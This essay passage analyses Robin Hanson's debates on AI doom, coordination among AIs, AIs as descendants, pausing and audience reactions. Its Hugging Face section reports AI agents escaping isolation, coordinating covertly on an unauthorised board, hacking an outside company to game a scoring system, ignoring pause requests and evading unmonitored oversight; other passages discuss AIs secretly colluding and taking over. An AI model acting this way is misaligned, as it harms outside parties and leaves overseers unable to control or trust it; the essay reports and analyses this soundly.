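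Shared laws would protect people only if the AIs kept needing protection from one another. Hanson complained on Bankless that people who tell AI disaster stories assume away every coordination problem. That is a fair complaint, but it would also be a mistake to assume that coordination will always be hard. One reader of Shapira's commentary pointed out that tens of millions of people often act together as a state, and wondered why AIs should all cancel each other out. AIs can also be copies of a single model, an advantage in coordinating that no group of people has. The debate produced no evidence on how large numbers of AIs would behave towards each other, but some appeared two years later.

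### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated computers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model running with fewer safeguards than the public versions.

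Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work without contacting each other. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents got in touch through an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to learn how to fool the test's scoring system.

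Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board, but those that did were quick to join the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. They often recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned task, but they were generally inclined to help their peers.

OpenAI took a long time to notice. Its own chronology gives these dates:

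| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days before the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known message for other agents | 68 |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI sees some of this activity in late May | 54 |
| 5 July | After the agents cause an outage, OpenAI opens a security investigation. Its repairs also clear the message board | 14 |
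| 8 July | Agents set up a new board | 11 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 8 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 3 |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents | 0 |

OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before it knew who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

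### Did the AIs check one another?

The agents had conflicts, as Hanson would predict. They interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and one accidentally impersonated another. They also invented rules to deal with these conflicts. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised owners of shared resources, asked each other to hold off, vetoed risky plans and began signing messages to prove who had sent them, and a few traded favours.

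Within about five days, the agents had made a crude start on the kind of order that Hanson says AIs will need. That order didn't protect Hugging Face, a company outside the group. The agents broke into its property while respecting each other's claims at least some of the time. Hanson had warned Shapira about separate systems, and the agents built one for themselves without any person deciding that they should.

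OpenAI describes some agents that left the board because they thought the hacking was wrong, and others that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another rejected the idea as manipulation. These refusals show that even copies of similar models don't always agree, but they didn't stop the attack, and OpenAI doesn't mention any agent alerting a person.

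This is weaker evidence against Hanson than it might seem, because the agents weren't rivals. They belonged to one company, had similar tasks and lost nothing when another agent succeeded. Greenblatt (2026), a short summary published under the same title, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Nearly all the rest came from the research model. The AIs Hanson describes would have different owners, who could lose money if someone else's agents broke in. To see how those AIs would behave, you would need to observe one company's agents attacking another company guarded by capable AIs.

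The incident does raise a problem for Hanson's picture of billions of AIs holding each other back. If a few companies supply most of the models, those billions might include only a few distinct kinds, and copies of one model may be more likely to cooperate than to compete.

AIs could also check one another if companies assigned some of them as guards. OpenAI says its automated monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI concluded this afterwards, once it knew what to look for and had adjusted the monitoring, so the monitors might do less well against a new kind of attack. It also ran a separate AI reviewer over records of the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is good evidence that such guards can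 help, but people still have to switch them on and act on the alerts.

The outside investigators themselves had to rely on AI reviewers, because the records were too long for three people to read. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and found that the AI reviewers were often unreliable. In one case, a reviewer failed to say clearly that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no evidence that it was deliberately covering for the agent, but even unintended leniency makes a reviewer worse at exposing misconduct. OpenAI also chose which dates they could investigate and could remove confidential information from their report.

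Hanson thinks people should deal with most AI problems once they appear in real systems, and OpenAI did respond to this one. It strengthened the isolation of its tests and now requires monitoring in more of them. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they get a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false. But one of the investigators, in a personal post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

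The law also played a role, but only after the damage was done. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, and its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm. Any lawsuit or fine would fall on OpenAI, which gives the company a good reason to watch its agents more closely. But Hanson's argument requires AIs to fear the consequences themselves once they no longer answer to human owners. Some of these agents had knowingly risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and it isn't obvious what a court could threaten them with.

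## Are AIs our descendants, and what counts as doom?

Even if law works as Hanson hopes, it would protect people's lives and savings but not keep them in charge. He expects AIs to take over running civilization and to have values that differ from ours. He thinks this would only continue what has always happened between generations.

### Disappointed ancestors

On Bankless, Hanson doubted that our ancestors of 10,000 or 100,000 years ago would be proud of us if they could see us. Even in the last thousand years, he said, people have given up much of what their ancestors held most dear, including their religions, patriotism and loyalty to clan. Every generation tries to train its children in its own culture, and the children drift away from it. Artificial minds could drift further, because the space of possible minds is vast and he thinks people will explore a lot of it. If alignment means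 guaranteeing that our distant descendants share our beliefs and never disappoint us, he said, it looks "kind of hard" compared with what has happened in history.

One of the hosts said this didn't worry him, since he expected something like it anyway. Hanson asked what he would think if a million years' worth of change came in a hundred years. The host thought he would mostly welcome it, but pointed out that Yudkowsky had predicted something different, the obliteration of humanity. Hanson replied that the two futures were more alike than they seemed, since in both our descendants have values unlike ours and might take things by force instead of trading for them. He named four differences between the two futures.

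| | Yudkowsky's scenario, as Hanson described it | Hanson's own scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Very fast | Unclear, and perhaps much faster than people think |
| Number of agents | One | Millions or billions |
| Distance from our values | As far as possible | Substantial but intermediate |
| Property rights | The AI ignores them | Change is mostly peaceful and lawful |

Many scenarios fall between the two columns, such as a fast change led by a dozen AI systems from three companies, in which the systems respected property only when doing so served their goals.

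Hanson had been making a version of this argument since at least 2012, when he responded to a paper by AI-risk researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. In his response, which a reader later copied to LessWrong as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion*, he said that their worries depend little on how artificial our descendants will be, and that faster change brings more conflict between generations either way. Someone replied that people have often had different values from their ancestors, but haven't typically had both the ability and the desire to exterminate them.

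That reply points to a weakness in the historical comparison. Most of the ancestors whose religions we rejected had died before we did so. If a million years of change happens in a hundred, the ancestors will still be around and will own things their successors want.

Hanson's own examples are harsher than a family drifting apart. In Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, a podcast recorded about ten years after his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he said that industrialists replaced farmers, farmers replaced foragers, and foragers replaced other primates. Each time, the new form came to dominate, and everyone else was at its mercy. He advised people in the old world to join the new one as best they can. Many of the foragers who lost their land to farmers were the farmers' neighbours, not their parents, and losing land to neighbours is closer to what Yudkowsky fears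 than having ungrateful children.

### Hoffman's objection

David Hoffman thought Hanson had overlooked the unbroken line from parents to children, which continues even if human culture changes. An AI, he argued, has no DNA or evolutionary history to give it values or judgement. He said it would be "completely rogue" at the moment of its creation, and that humans and AIs would not understand each other.

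Hanson answered that companies model AIs on people so that the AIs can fill human jobs. An AI lawyer, for example, would have to talk somewhat like a human lawyer. He was quite confident that our AIs would be more like us than aliens' AIs would be.

That last comparison sets a very low bar, since a wolf is probably more like us than anything from another galaxy and can still be dangerous.

One host asked whether Hanson meant that AIs would pick up our values by osmosis from the engineers. Hanson asked in return how the host thought his children came to be like him. He said anthropologists have found that people think and behave very differently depending on the culture they grew up in. In his view, the people around you seem similar to you mostly because you share a culture, and much less because of anything innate.

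If people get most of their values from culture, a machine that learns from human writing might absorb much of what a child absorbs. But Hanson also acknowledged "some rough human universals", and Hoffman's worry is about those. People in every culture get hungry, grow old, need company and usually care about their children. No parent has to teach a baby to want company. Human culture can drift only as far as people with these needs can tolerate. An AI's training text describes these wants, and Hoffman was asking whether the AI also acquires them.

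When a host suggested that Hanson was saying all life has something in common, Hanson replied that he was trying to show how different our descendants could become. He said that if the hosts were scared of foom, maybe they should be scared of this too.

### Acting like a lawyer

A system that acts like a human in a job doesn't necessarily have human goals. A client who sees only the contracts his human lawyer drafts can still assume that she wants to keep her licence and stay out of prison, and that she probably has friends who would be ashamed of her if she robbed him. He can assume this because she is human, and he could learn hardly any of it from the contracts.

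If an AI drafts the same contracts, he knows that it can draft them and has done so under the conditions so far. It might want to help him, to get good ratings, or to stay in use until it has better options. All three aims lead to the same contract, so he would find out which one it had only when they called for different actions. Hanson's AI taxi driver raises the same problem.

In his April 2023 Quillette essay, *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson conceded that AIs designed to be roughly like people might act weirdly in unusual situations and deceive us when they could get away with it. He wrote that humans might do the same, which is why we test people in unusual situations and watch them more closely when circumstances change quickly. He also argued that the companies that make AIs, and their customers, "roughly" choose the AIs' values and mostly suffer the consequences of mistakes.

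Readers on LessWrong disputed whether developers can "roughly" choose an AI's values. In the comments on *“What Are Reasonable AI Fears?” by Robin Hanson* (2023), a post of extracts from the essay, one reader called this the crux and sided with Yudkowsky, who thinks that current technology can't do anything close to that. Another disagreed, arguing that anyone who had used GPT-4 could see that its makers had roughly chosen its values, especially compared with reports of the raw model before training on human feedback. This reader granted that it might all be deception but thought that was unlikely.

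GPT-4 is good evidence that developers can shape behaviour across a wide range of ordinary requests, which few people on either side would have expected in 2008. It is weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do in untested conditions. Another commenter cited Nate Soares's prediction of a "sharp left turn", in which a system becomes very good at things far outside its training and its alignment fails to carry over. The same commenter thought "the same applies to humans" didn't address the danger of a superintelligence, since precautions that catch a dishonest employee might not catch something much cleverer than its inspectors. Nobody has observed a sharp left turn, but Hanson's remedy of testing works only while the testers can understand what they see.

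Yudkowsky and Soares restated the opposite view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Asterisk's review, *More Was Possible*, summarises their argument that the AI will be "incomprehensibly alien" rather than malicious, because whatever values people try to give it will warp beyond recognition as it improves itself. They also argue that keeping humans alive won't be the most efficient way for it to achieve whatever goals it ends up with. Hanson's response, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, appeared on Overcoming Bias in September 2025. Its title turns the book's warning about AI into a question about change of any kind, which fits his belief that our descendants' values will end up far from ours anyway. That belief is in tension with his other objection to the doom story, that a radical change of goals is one unlikely step in a long chain.

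### Genes made of culture

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published in Quillette in August 2023, Hanson wrote that human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants" rather than rival aliens living alongside us. People evolved to fear strange and powerful competitors, but he thinks turning that fear on one's own descendants is a "huge evolutionary mistake", since natural selection favours instincts that help descendants, even very different ones.

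Hanson defines your "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour. For billions of years these were mostly in DNA, but he says that for at least the last ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture. Developers are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty. These AIs will build later AIs and tend to pass those tendencies on. He concludes that AIs carry your genes, in this sense, and are your descendants.

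*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics, the study of how ideas and habits spread by copying, argues that Hanson confuses two kinds of inheritance. An AI may inherit our ideas, but it won't inherit our DNA unless someone makes a considerable effort to preserve it. On this view, people who protest against AIs replacing humanity are objecting to competition from another lineage, which isn't an evolutionary mistake. The post adds that Hanson's scheme would also count the gut bacteria people excrete as their descendants, even though natural selection gives people no reason to favour those bacteria.

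Hanson supports his case with an analogy to someone who wants to forbid people from leaving Earth, because space is so big that its inhabitants would one day dominate and might kill everyone at home. He thinks this is a mistake, because no space people exist yet, and those who go will be our descendants as much as those who stay. But he adds that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. In the case of AI, this exception covers nearly every parent, since no human child is likely to be as well suited to a world of artificial minds as an AI is. Hanson can reply that the AIs are the parent's descendants too, but that will persuade only someone who already accepts his definition of a gene.

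Neither side should expect evolution to settle what people ought to want. People use contraception without feeling obliged to have as many descendants as possible. Hanson's list of laughter, friendship and liberty is more persuasive than his biological argument, because many people would feel some kinship with a machine that really cared about those things. But his phrase "express and value" sets two requirements, and language models have so far clearly met only the first.

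### Reasonable fears

The April essay goes through people's fears of AI in order, beginning with those Hanson finds most reasonable. He blames much of the rest on "othering", or treating a group as dangerous because it is different. He thinks people usually do better by trading with their enemies than by trying to control or isolate them. Carlsmith, whose estimates of the risk are much higher than Hanson's, takes this criticism seriously enough to have written an essay on it. He thinks people are right to be wary of anyone who seeks extreme control over the future, and he sees that ambition on both the human and the machine side of Yudkowsky's story.

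To analyze the economic fears, Hanson divided the world into AIs, the people who own AIs or what AIs need (such as hardware, energy and land), and everyone else. As AIs become more valuable, wealth should shift towards the first two groups, and almost everybody alive is in the third. If the shift came suddenly, most people would lose their wages and most of their wealth, and without enough charity they might starve. Hanson didn't think this was the most likely outcome, but he thought it was likely enough to plan for.

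Hanson proposes that people, or benefactors acting for them, buy insurance that pays out only if AI suddenly takes most jobs. The payouts would come from a worldwide portfolio of assets that would boom if that happened. He prefers this to local taxes and a basic income because the new wealth might be concentrated in a few places. Insurance would also help people without savings, whom his argument about retirees leaves out. But someone has to pay the premiums in advance, which is hardest for the people who most need the cover.

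Hanson also warned against enslaving AIs that could resent it, because they might revolt. He thinks freeing them would cost little. AIs are easy to copy, so their numbers would grow until their wages barely covered the cost of running them, leaving little profit for an owner.

This is hard to reconcile with his expectation that AIs might gradually become richer than people, since a worker on subsistence wages can't save much. Hanson does mention other ways AIs could become richer. They might be more patient or better protected from theft, or they might collect what economists call agency rents, the extra that a manager can take when the owners can't see what he is doing. A common worry is that these rents would grow as AIs became cleverer than their owners, and Hanson replies that the economics literature doesn't support this. That isn't very reassuring, because economists have only been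 able to study managers about as clever as the people they work for.

Hanson discussed foom last and put its probability at "much less than one percent". He said that AI "isn't the fundamental problem" behind the fear that endless change might take civilization somewhere we don't want to go. A LessWrong reader was unconvinced, because the largest extinction risks all seem to come from new technologies. The reader compared Hanson's claim to saying that nuclear weapons weren't the problem, only the Soviet Union's willingness to use them.

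### Two futures, two numbers

People who agree about the future can still state very different P(doom) figures, as two invented cases show.

In the peaceful case, AIs do nearly all the work by 2150 and own nearly everything, having lawfully earned or bought it. People live comfortably on their investments, but their decisions no longer matter much, and the population shrinks each generation because they have few children. In the violent case, a coalition of AIs decides that it no longer needs human property rights and kills nearly everyone by the same date.

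Anna counts any permanent loss of human control as doom, while Ben counts only mass death. They agree on how likely each outcome is.

| Outcome by 2150 | Chance, according to both | Does Anna call it doom? | Does Ben? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs kill nearly everyone | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| AIs displace people peacefully | 60% | Yes | No |
| People stay in charge | 38% | No | No |
| **P(doom)** | | **62%** | **2%** |

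Their figures differ by a factor of 31, though they would make all the same bets. Even estimates of violent doom can be confusing, because Hanson's figure of under 1% covers only foom and leaves out a revolution by many AIs. Someone could agree with him completely about foom, give such a revolution a 5% chance, and state a P(doom) several times his.

Definitions don't explain the whole gap between Hanson and Shapira, who really do disagree about whether a machine is likely to kill everybody. They matter more in the case of David Duvenaud, who talked with Hanson and Agnes Callard in May 2023. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice and runs a podcast, he put the chance of doom by 2100 at 70–80%. By doom he meant the destruction of much of what humanity values, and he thought it could happen even if developers solved alignment. (He recorded this in August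 2025, so it isn't a guide to what he told Hanson two years earlier.)

Duvenaud calls the process "gradual disempowerment". States treat their people well largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they will have less reason to do so once machines can fill those roles. He compared humanity to a king who begins by owning everything and ends as a figurehead with a small allowance. Nobody has to break the law at any stage, so the process is fairly close to Hanson's peaceful scenario, though Duvenaud objects to the outcome. Duvenaud also expects it within the lifetime of people already born, while Hanson has usually thought machines are much further from taking most jobs.

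Hanson told Info-Tech that he doesn't put much stock in the future sharing his cultural values. He wants many more lives about as happy and meaningful as human lives have been, in a civilization that keeps growing in capacity, wisdom and extent. By that standard, a galaxy full of contented AIs would be a success, and a small, comfortable humanity that stayed on Earth forever would be closer to a failure. This view explains much of his hostility to regulation.

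### Pausing

Adams and Hoffman asked Hanson about the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. He said people wouldn't know much more after six months. He thought the main purpose of the pause would be to give governments time to make it permanent, or at least to pass a law that could extend it.

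He compared this with nuclear power. In his account, regulators began around 1970 to let safety requirements rise whenever there was money left to spend on them, so nuclear energy could never become cheaper than the alternatives. People stayed afraid however safe the plants became. He expected the same with AI, because people want reassurances that nobody can give for decades, and their underlying fear is that AIs will be different and might outcompete them.

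He also thought a ban would be hard to enforce. The basic software is public, so a limit on billion-dollar projects would leave many smaller ones, and if a pause weren't global, the United States would mostly just lose its lead. But when a host asked whether he would support an enforceable pause, he said no.

In his April essay, Hanson suggests extending liability law to AI failures that hurt outsiders more than the companies responsible, and perhaps requiring those companies to carry insurance. But he worries about a worldwide agreement to stop AI development. He told Bankless that elites in different countries now talk mainly to one another and settle on the same policies, as they did over COVID and medical ethics, and that people like this because it feels like solving problems together. He fears it could go on for thousands of years, with everyone agreeing to ban one strange technology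 after another. Eventually they would forbid anyone to leave for another star, since colonists would be beyond their control and might come back as rivals.

Hanson acknowledged the drawbacks of the alternative. He said that people already feel they weren't built for the world they live in, and that this will get worse. The future he prefers includes conflict, possibly war, and descendants who take apart much of the untouched universe and sometimes leave it ugly.

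But if the future is as long as Hanson hopes, a short pause would use up very little of it. Suppose civilization could flourish for a million years. A fifty-year delay would take up 0.005% of that time. If the chance of a ruinous foom is 1%, and the delay allowed researchers to cut that chance by a tenth, it would save 0.1% of the future on average, twenty times what was lost. The delay itself is therefore not a good objection. Hanson needs the further claim that a pause is likely to become permanent, although in this example a chance of about one in a thousand would be enough to cancel the benefit. His main evidence that the chance is higher than that is nuclear power. It is a fair example of fear outlasting its causes, but dozens of countries still run reactors or plan to build them, so the world never fully agreed to stop.

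## How hosts, listeners and readers judged the exchanges

Nobody seems to have measured whether Hanson changed any minds, though this would be useful to know because arguments about pausing AI are partly a contest for public opinion. The available evidence consists of scattered remarks by hosts, bloggers and commenters, many of whom had already taken a side. Praise from people who already agreed with Hanson is weak evidence about his arguments, so the more useful remarks are those that went against what the person making them believed or hoped.

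### The Bankless hosts

Adams and Hoffman were hoping for reassurance. Introducing Hanson's episode on Bankless, Adams called it a sequel and "the answer" to the episode that had filled him with dread. The contradictory titles, "We're All Gonna Die" and "We're NOT Going to Die", reflect the guests' views and don't show that the hosts had switched sides. Adams explained that the first title was correct because it was basically what Yudkowsky had said. The second likewise summarizes Hanson's position, but makes it sound more reassuring than it was. Adams's own takeaways include that people might become the AIs' pets, and that a civil war with AI is more likely than one AI eating everybody.

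Both hosts enjoyed the conversation. Hoffman described the AI part as the other half of a debate the show had already begun, and thought the episode got really interesting when Hanson turned to aliens. Both hosts said they would buy the episode's digital collectible, which Bankless was about to sell, and one of them already owned Yudkowsky's.

Adams also said he was dying to ask Hoffman which of the two thinkers had the stronger case. He saved the question for the "debrief", a separate recording, normally for paying subscribers, in which the hosts discuss an episode. They had released their half-hour debrief on Yudkowsky to everyone because, according to the notes to Bankless' *DEBRIEF* (2023), it was too good not to share and "the fate of humanity might depend on it". They offered the debrief on Hanson only to subscribers, so free listeners could hear their reaction to the frightening guest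 but not to the reassuring one. No public account of their answer to Adams's question has been found.

Hoffman had been the calmer of the two hosts in February, and the best clue to what he thought after Hanson's episode is how he promoted the next guest, Paul Christiano. Christiano had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI and now ran the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. His episode, Bankless' *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023), came out a week after Hanson's appeared on the show's site. In *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, Hoffman summed up Hanson's view as "possible… still not probable". He then reported that Christiano put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at 10–20%, and told readers, "This is not a drill."

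It's hard to read that as written by someone Hanson had reassured. But it was also an advertisement, and alarm helps sell episodes. Hoffman exaggerated in at least one place, writing that Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, had called for a pause on all AI development, when the institute's letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Still, the hosts had wanted the series to make them feel better. In their blurb for the Christiano collectible on OpenSea (2023), a marketplace for digital tokens, they described themselves as "on a mission to calm our fears on AI". Because Hoffman's continued alarm went against that hope, it is more informative than his enthusiasm for Hanson.

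But Hoffman could have accepted everything Hanson said about foom and still found Christiano frightening. The same blurb quotes Christiano as saying that an AI that comes out of the blue isn't the most likely way for people to die. Christiano worried more about a world that had already deployed AI everywhere, so that the systems could easily kill everyone if they tried. Hanson's estimate of under 1% was for the AI out of the blue, and he had told the hosts that a war between humans and robots was far more likely. Hoffman's newsletter presents the three guests as answering the same question, but Hanson and Christiano had mostly answered different ones.

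### Hanania's two kinds of trust

Hanania was unusually open about how he made up his mind. He joked that when he discovered Hanson had spent years arguing with Yudkowsky, his rule of trusting "smart-seeming arrogant doomers" conflicted with his rule of trusting Robin Hanson. Newcomers to a technical dispute can't check most of the claims, so they have to decide whom to believe, and here both sides showed the usual signs of competence.

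Hanania came away "much more optimistic about the possibility of my children reaching adulthood". This is the clearest report of a changed mind from any of the hosts, and he wasn't simply repeating an old opinion, since Yudkowsky's episode had taken him aback only weeks before. But he may have been swayed partly by admiration for Hanson, who had been on his podcast before and whom he praised as having "an extremely rare form of intelligence". He also hadn't heard Yudkowsky answer any of Hanson's points.

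The listener's optimism was also limited, and someone else could have believed everything in the same interview and found it depressing. He knew that Hanson expects artificial life to take over eventually, and he described the planet's future rulers as our "deformed and misshapen descendants". He still considered Hanson much more optimistic than Yudkowsky, because Hanson didn't guarantee that anything would happen in our lifetime and because the machines would probably have something in common with people for a while.

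Hanania promised to go on looking for doomers who might change his mind back, and he did later debate Shapira on Doom Debates.

### Shapira's verdict on his own debate

Shapira's judgment of the 2024 debate grew more favourable within a few days. On 10 July, two days after the debate came out, Shapira (2024) wrote in *Robin Hanson & Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* that he and Hanson had brought out some of their cruxes, "though by no means all". On 12 July, in the notes to his analysis episode on Doom Debates, he asked whether they had isolated the cruxes and answered, "I actually think we did!" He still thought he was right about them and promised to explain why. After reviewing the recording for five hours for that episode, he identified two main cruxes: whether a single mind can become vastly superhuman, and whether economic data would give a warning in time.

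Shapira says he tries to get his guests to agree with him on what the crux is, not to win debates or convert them. That's a sensible goal, but it requires Hanson's agreement, and Hanson doesn't appear to have endorsed the two cruxes. Near the end of the debate, Hanson said he still wasn't very clear about the scenario that worried Shapira most, and that it wasn't the one he had expected.

The list of two also looks too short. When a reader asked what could lower his P(doom), Shapira said the most likely thing would be learning that AI is much further from human intelligence than it seems, perhaps fifty years or more, as Hanson appears to think. Alignment research would then have a better chance of working. Shapira defines a crux as a belief that would alter your conclusion if you changed it, so by his own account the date of human-level AI is one. He mentioned two others, that governments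 might coordinate on a pause or that alignment might be easier than he expects. His more modest verdict of 10 July seems closer to the truth.

Shapira said he had read everybody's feedback on YouTube and Twitter, and that listeners liked the debate. Their main criticism was that it came off more like an interview, with Shapira asking Hanson a lot of questions without "nailing" him and being less forceful than he was with other guests. Shapira thought the criticism was fair.

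The host's summary is second-hand, and he chose which complaints to repeat, but he had little reason to invent criticism of himself. Listeners who were disappointed that he hadn't refuted his guest had probably decided beforehand that the guest was wrong, yet even they thought Hanson hadn't lost.

There were few written reactions. Shapira's LessWrong announcement has four comments, three of them about the quality of the transcript. In the fourth, a commenter called Hanson's ideas about the accumulation of culture "kinda silly" without explaining why.

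### Readers for and against

On 17 April 2023, the day Hanson's Bankless episode reached the public feed, the blogger Bill Benzon recommended it in *A strange and interesting podcast on AI, AI Doom, and the future*. He wrote that Yudkowsky had blindsided two hosts who knew about crypto but not AI, and that Hanson "patiently pours water" on Yudkowsky's version of the future. Benzon said he already considered AI doom "more mythical than real", and he didn't report that Hanson's arguments had persuaded anyone. He didn't necessarily endorse any of the discussion, and he found Hanson's own future of uploaded minds strange too. The episode interested him mainly as a case of future shock, Alvin Toffler's phrase for the disorientation caused by too much change too fast.

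The same day, a commenter on Hanania's interview complained that Hanson had "heavily strawmanned" Yudkowsky. The commenter argued that people will keep making AIs more capable until some may be able to foom and get away with it, and that the danger doesn't require one research AI to improve itself with malicious intent while its makers fail to notice.

The reader had a point, though "heavily" is too strong. Yudkowsky did describe to Bankless a single AI that improves rapidly and conceals what it is doing, so Hanson didn't make those parts up. But Yudkowsky's AI starts with a big advance at a research lab, while Hanson asked Hanania to imagine a venture so minor that the world had hardly noticed it. Hanson also has the system's priorities change radically as it grows, while Yudkowsky thinks developers don't know how to give it the right goals in the first place. Both changes make the story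 sound less likely than Yudkowsky's version.

Hanson had already given Hanania an explanation for such complaints. When a small group adopts an unusual view, he said, its members develop detailed arguments and their own vocabulary, and talk mostly to each other. Outsiders ask only whether the basic idea is plausible, and the insiders are upset that nobody engages with the details. Hanson added that insiders would rather respond to a famous person who dismisses them than to an obscure one who has read their work. This may well describe how it feels to be a long-standing critic, but it doesn't help establish whether a particular complaint is true. His example of such a group, 9/11 conspiracy theorists, was also unlikely to win over anyone who believes in foom.

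Another of Hanania's readers thought Hanson had glossed over principal–agent problems, in which someone hired to act for you may not do so. The reader imagined an "AI Leon Trotsky" that tells the public the system is cheating them and promises a better society. If it is cleverer than everyone else, it should win the political struggle. People might hope to counter it with AIs of their own, but those AIs could work out that Trotsky really means to put AIs in charge, and secretly help it while pretending to oppose it.

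This is a good objection to Hanson's reliance on rival AIs, and it holds even if no single machine outgrows the rest. Hanson had written about agency problems in general, including in his 2019 post "Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?", which is on Hanania's reading list above the transcript. But his reassurances about agency rents come from research on human managers, and they may not apply to Trotsky's secret allies. A third reader said only that Hanson had always struck him as "outlandishly smart".

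One commenter on Shapira's written analysis was already sceptical of doom but still criticised Hanson. The commenter called him "an uncooperative thought-experiment participant", though one with "a decently considered position", and thought he seemed not to have looked at the main doom scenarios. The commenter also thought that calling corporations superintelligent showed Hanson hadn't taken in how the other side uses the word.

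On testing, the same reader thought Hanson deserved more credit than doomers give him. He argued that the people who built the atomic bomb planned a great deal in the abstract but also developed many safeguards as they built prototypes and ran into trouble. Developers could do the same with a future model by training it, giving it no authority to act, teaching several people to study it without following its instructions, and using the previous model to help assess it. But if Hanson's advice was to release the model and then deal with the problems, the reader found little comfort in it. Shapira replied that nuclear weapons were hardly a success story, since luck was half the reason society had survived them. The commenter ended up about as unreassured by Hanson's thoughts as by his own. Because he was inclined to agree with Hanson, his verdict is more damaging than anything Shapira's allies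 wrote.

### Hanson's explanation of his opponents

Hanson published his own assessment on Overcoming Bias in May 2023, after most of the fourteen conversations he had arranged. He looked for the one factor that would best explain why people disagreed so much, and decided it was how strongly they favored humans over AIs. He didn't grade the conversations or mention anyone changing their mind, himself included.

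He compared this with partiality towards one's own sex, race or country. People who feel it strongly tend to think worse of outsiders' abilities and motives, and to believe that each group has a fixed essence. Similarly, he wrote, those most partial to humans expect AIs to be more selfish, more deceptive and better at coordinating a revolt. They expect future *humans* to change slowly and stay within the bounds of some human core. They also credit today's peace to goodwill between people, whereas Hanson credits law and competition. His evidence was that these opinions go together, which he argued would be puzzling without partiality as a common cause.

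The link between feeling little kinship with AIs and expecting catastrophe isn't very puzzling, because somebody who becomes convinced, for whatever reason, that AIs will be powerful and alien has grounds to expect deception and revolt, and will probably feel less kinship with them as a result. Hanson, who had only his impressions from the conversations, allowed that causes run in both directions, but the correlation can't show which one matters more. Researchers could test this by asking people how much they would care about the welfare of an AI that was certain to be harmless, and checking whether their answers predicted their forecasts of catastrophe.

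One of his readers proposed a different explanation, writing that Hanson talks about future AIs having different values, but many of the people he had talked to doubt that AIs would have values at all. If automated factories went on building self-driving Teslas after humanity was gone, Hanson might see successors with unfamiliar tastes, while his opponents would see a process with nobody there to enjoy it. A person could hold the second view without any prejudice in favour of humans. Yudkowsky's remarks on Bankless fit this explanation better than Hanson's theory. He said the thing to fear was a more general intelligence whose purposes we wouldn't recognise as nice "even in the most cosmopolitan and embracing senses".

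Hanson also applied his theory to himself. He wrote that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him more tolerant of strange styles of thought than most people are, but that this "doesn't obviously make me wrong". That's true, and his opponents' forecasts could likewise be right even if they do feel partial to humans. Partiality therefore can't settle the dispute, and Hanson seems to have recognised this. He added that even if he felt as they do, he would think it far too early for strong regulation, because the case for an early apocalypse needs too many unlikely things to coincide.

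### What a vote could have shown

No before-and-after audience vote on any of Hanson's exchanges is known. The obvious comparison is the Munk Debate of June 2023 in Toronto, where the audience voted on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued that it does, against Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. The audience favoured Tegmark and Bengio by 67% to 33% before the debate and by 64% to 36% afterwards. The Munk Debates award victory to the side that gains support, so LeCun and Mitchell won by three points, although most of the audience still disagreed with them.

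Three points is a net change, so 10% of the audience might have moved one way and 7% the other. The shift could also be partly an accident of who voted. If a different thousand people had voted each time, chance alone would typically shift the result by about two points. The audience also wasn't a representative sample of the public, since people who buy tickets to a debate on AI have probably thought about it more than most. In a YouGov survey quoted on Overcoming Bias, 46% of 20,810 American adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, though the survey asked a different question from the debate poll.

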